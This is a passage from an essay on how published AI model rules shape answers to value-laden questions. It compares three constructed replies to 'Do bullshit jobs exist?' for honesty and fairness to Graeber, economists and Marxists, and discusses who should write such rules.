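The usual reply to the critic is that people who disagree about values need a shared procedure. OpenAI argues that published rules help people coordinate despite their disagreements, because anyone can check whether a behaviour was intended and the company has to make changes openly. If a developer trained its assistant to answer as a critical theorist would, market economists could make the same complaint as Zajko, and other developers would have an equally good claim to install their own doctrines.

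This shows that there should be a procedure, but not that companies should write it alone. Cleaners and office workers could help draft the rules for questions about work, and the rules could require a model to mention who benefits from each definition. OpenAI admitted in February 2025 that its early pilot studies of public opinion did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Carlsmith suggests that official democratic processes might one day review such documents.

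### Three full answers

The rules leave room for quite different replies to "Do bullshit jobs exist?" The three below were constructed for comparison, and each is a reasonably good example of its type. The first gives a verdict:

> Yes, though they are probably less common than David Graeber claimed. When two companies in a dispute each hire more lawyers because the other has, much of the extra work cancels out. A job like that is pointless, even if it pays well and the lawyer enjoys it. But surveys don't support Graeber's estimate that over half of all work is pointless, or his claim that such jobs are increasing rapidly.

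The facts in this answer are defensible, and it is easy to understand and argue with. Its weakness is that it calls the lawyer's job pointless as though this were a finding, when it depends on a choice of definition. An economist who judges jobs by what clients willingly pay for would reject that definition, but the answer doesn't acknowledge the disagreement. Adding "if work has to benefit society as a whole" would make the answer much more honest, though a worker who wants to know about her own job would still learn little from it.

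The second surveys the main views:

> Graeber argued that many office jobs are pointless and survive because managers gain status from having staff. Many economists reply that competitive firms can't afford to pay people for nothing, and that specialised work can look pointless to the person doing it. Marxists tend to say jobs feel pointless because workers don't control them. Some sociologists think organisations create jobs to look respectable to outsiders.

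This would help a student who needs to know which theories to read about, and it includes Marxists, whom the verdict ignores. Every sentence in it is true, but it mentions no evidence, so a reader could easily conclude that all the claims are equally well supported. Its last sentence would fit almost any dispute, and comes close to what Anthropic calls epistemic cowardice. It also isn't entirely fair to economists, because it leaves out those who agree that some profitable work is wasteful.

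The third states the evidence, identifies the value choice and explains what follows from each option:

> In surveys from 2015, between about 5% and 37% of workers said something like "my job is useless", depending on the country and the question. Repeated surveys don't show a rapid increase. These figures don't measure how many jobs achieve nothing, because bad management can make useful work feel useless. How many jobs are pointless also depends partly on what you think work is for. If a job is pointless only when no well-informed employer would pay for it, such jobs are probably uncommon in competitive industries. If a job has to add something for society as a whole, there are probably more pointless ones, because some profitable work, like that of opposing lawyers, may largely cancel out. If you care most about whether workers see any point in their own jobs, the surveys are a reasonable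 guide. Evidence can't settle which of these standards to use. If you're asking about your own job, what do you do, and who uses it?

This is the most honest of the three answers, because a reader can tell which statements rest on evidence and which depend on a standard. Graeber and his critics would each find their main idea in it, and it gives a worried worker a way to continue. But it is long, and someone who wanted a yes or no may find it evasive. Somebody could still dispute its choices. It puts the employer's standard before society's, leaves out the Marxist explanation, and doesn't address who has the power to decide what counts as useful.

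A shorter version can keep most of the benefit:

> Some people think their own jobs are useless, but whether many jobs are useless depends on whether, for a job to be useful, it only has to be worth paying for or has to benefit society as a whole.

Anthropic suggests choosing between replies by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. The people who ask about bullshit jobs might include students, managers, admirers of Graeber and employees thinking of resigning. The verdict applies one standard to all of them, while the survey of views leaves them to find the evidence themselves. The third answer is the best default for such a mixed group, although any one of them might have preferred a different answer.

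The user may then ask for the model's own opinion on which standard is right. Because the user has asked, Anthropic's rules would let Claude either give an opinion or openly decline. A good reply might be that workers' own verdicts are a poor measure of whether a job is useful to others, because bad treatment affects those verdicts, and that no similar evidence decides between the other two standards. Replying "I have no view" would be riskier, and it would also be misleading if the model applied the employer's standard nine times out of ten when nobody specified one.
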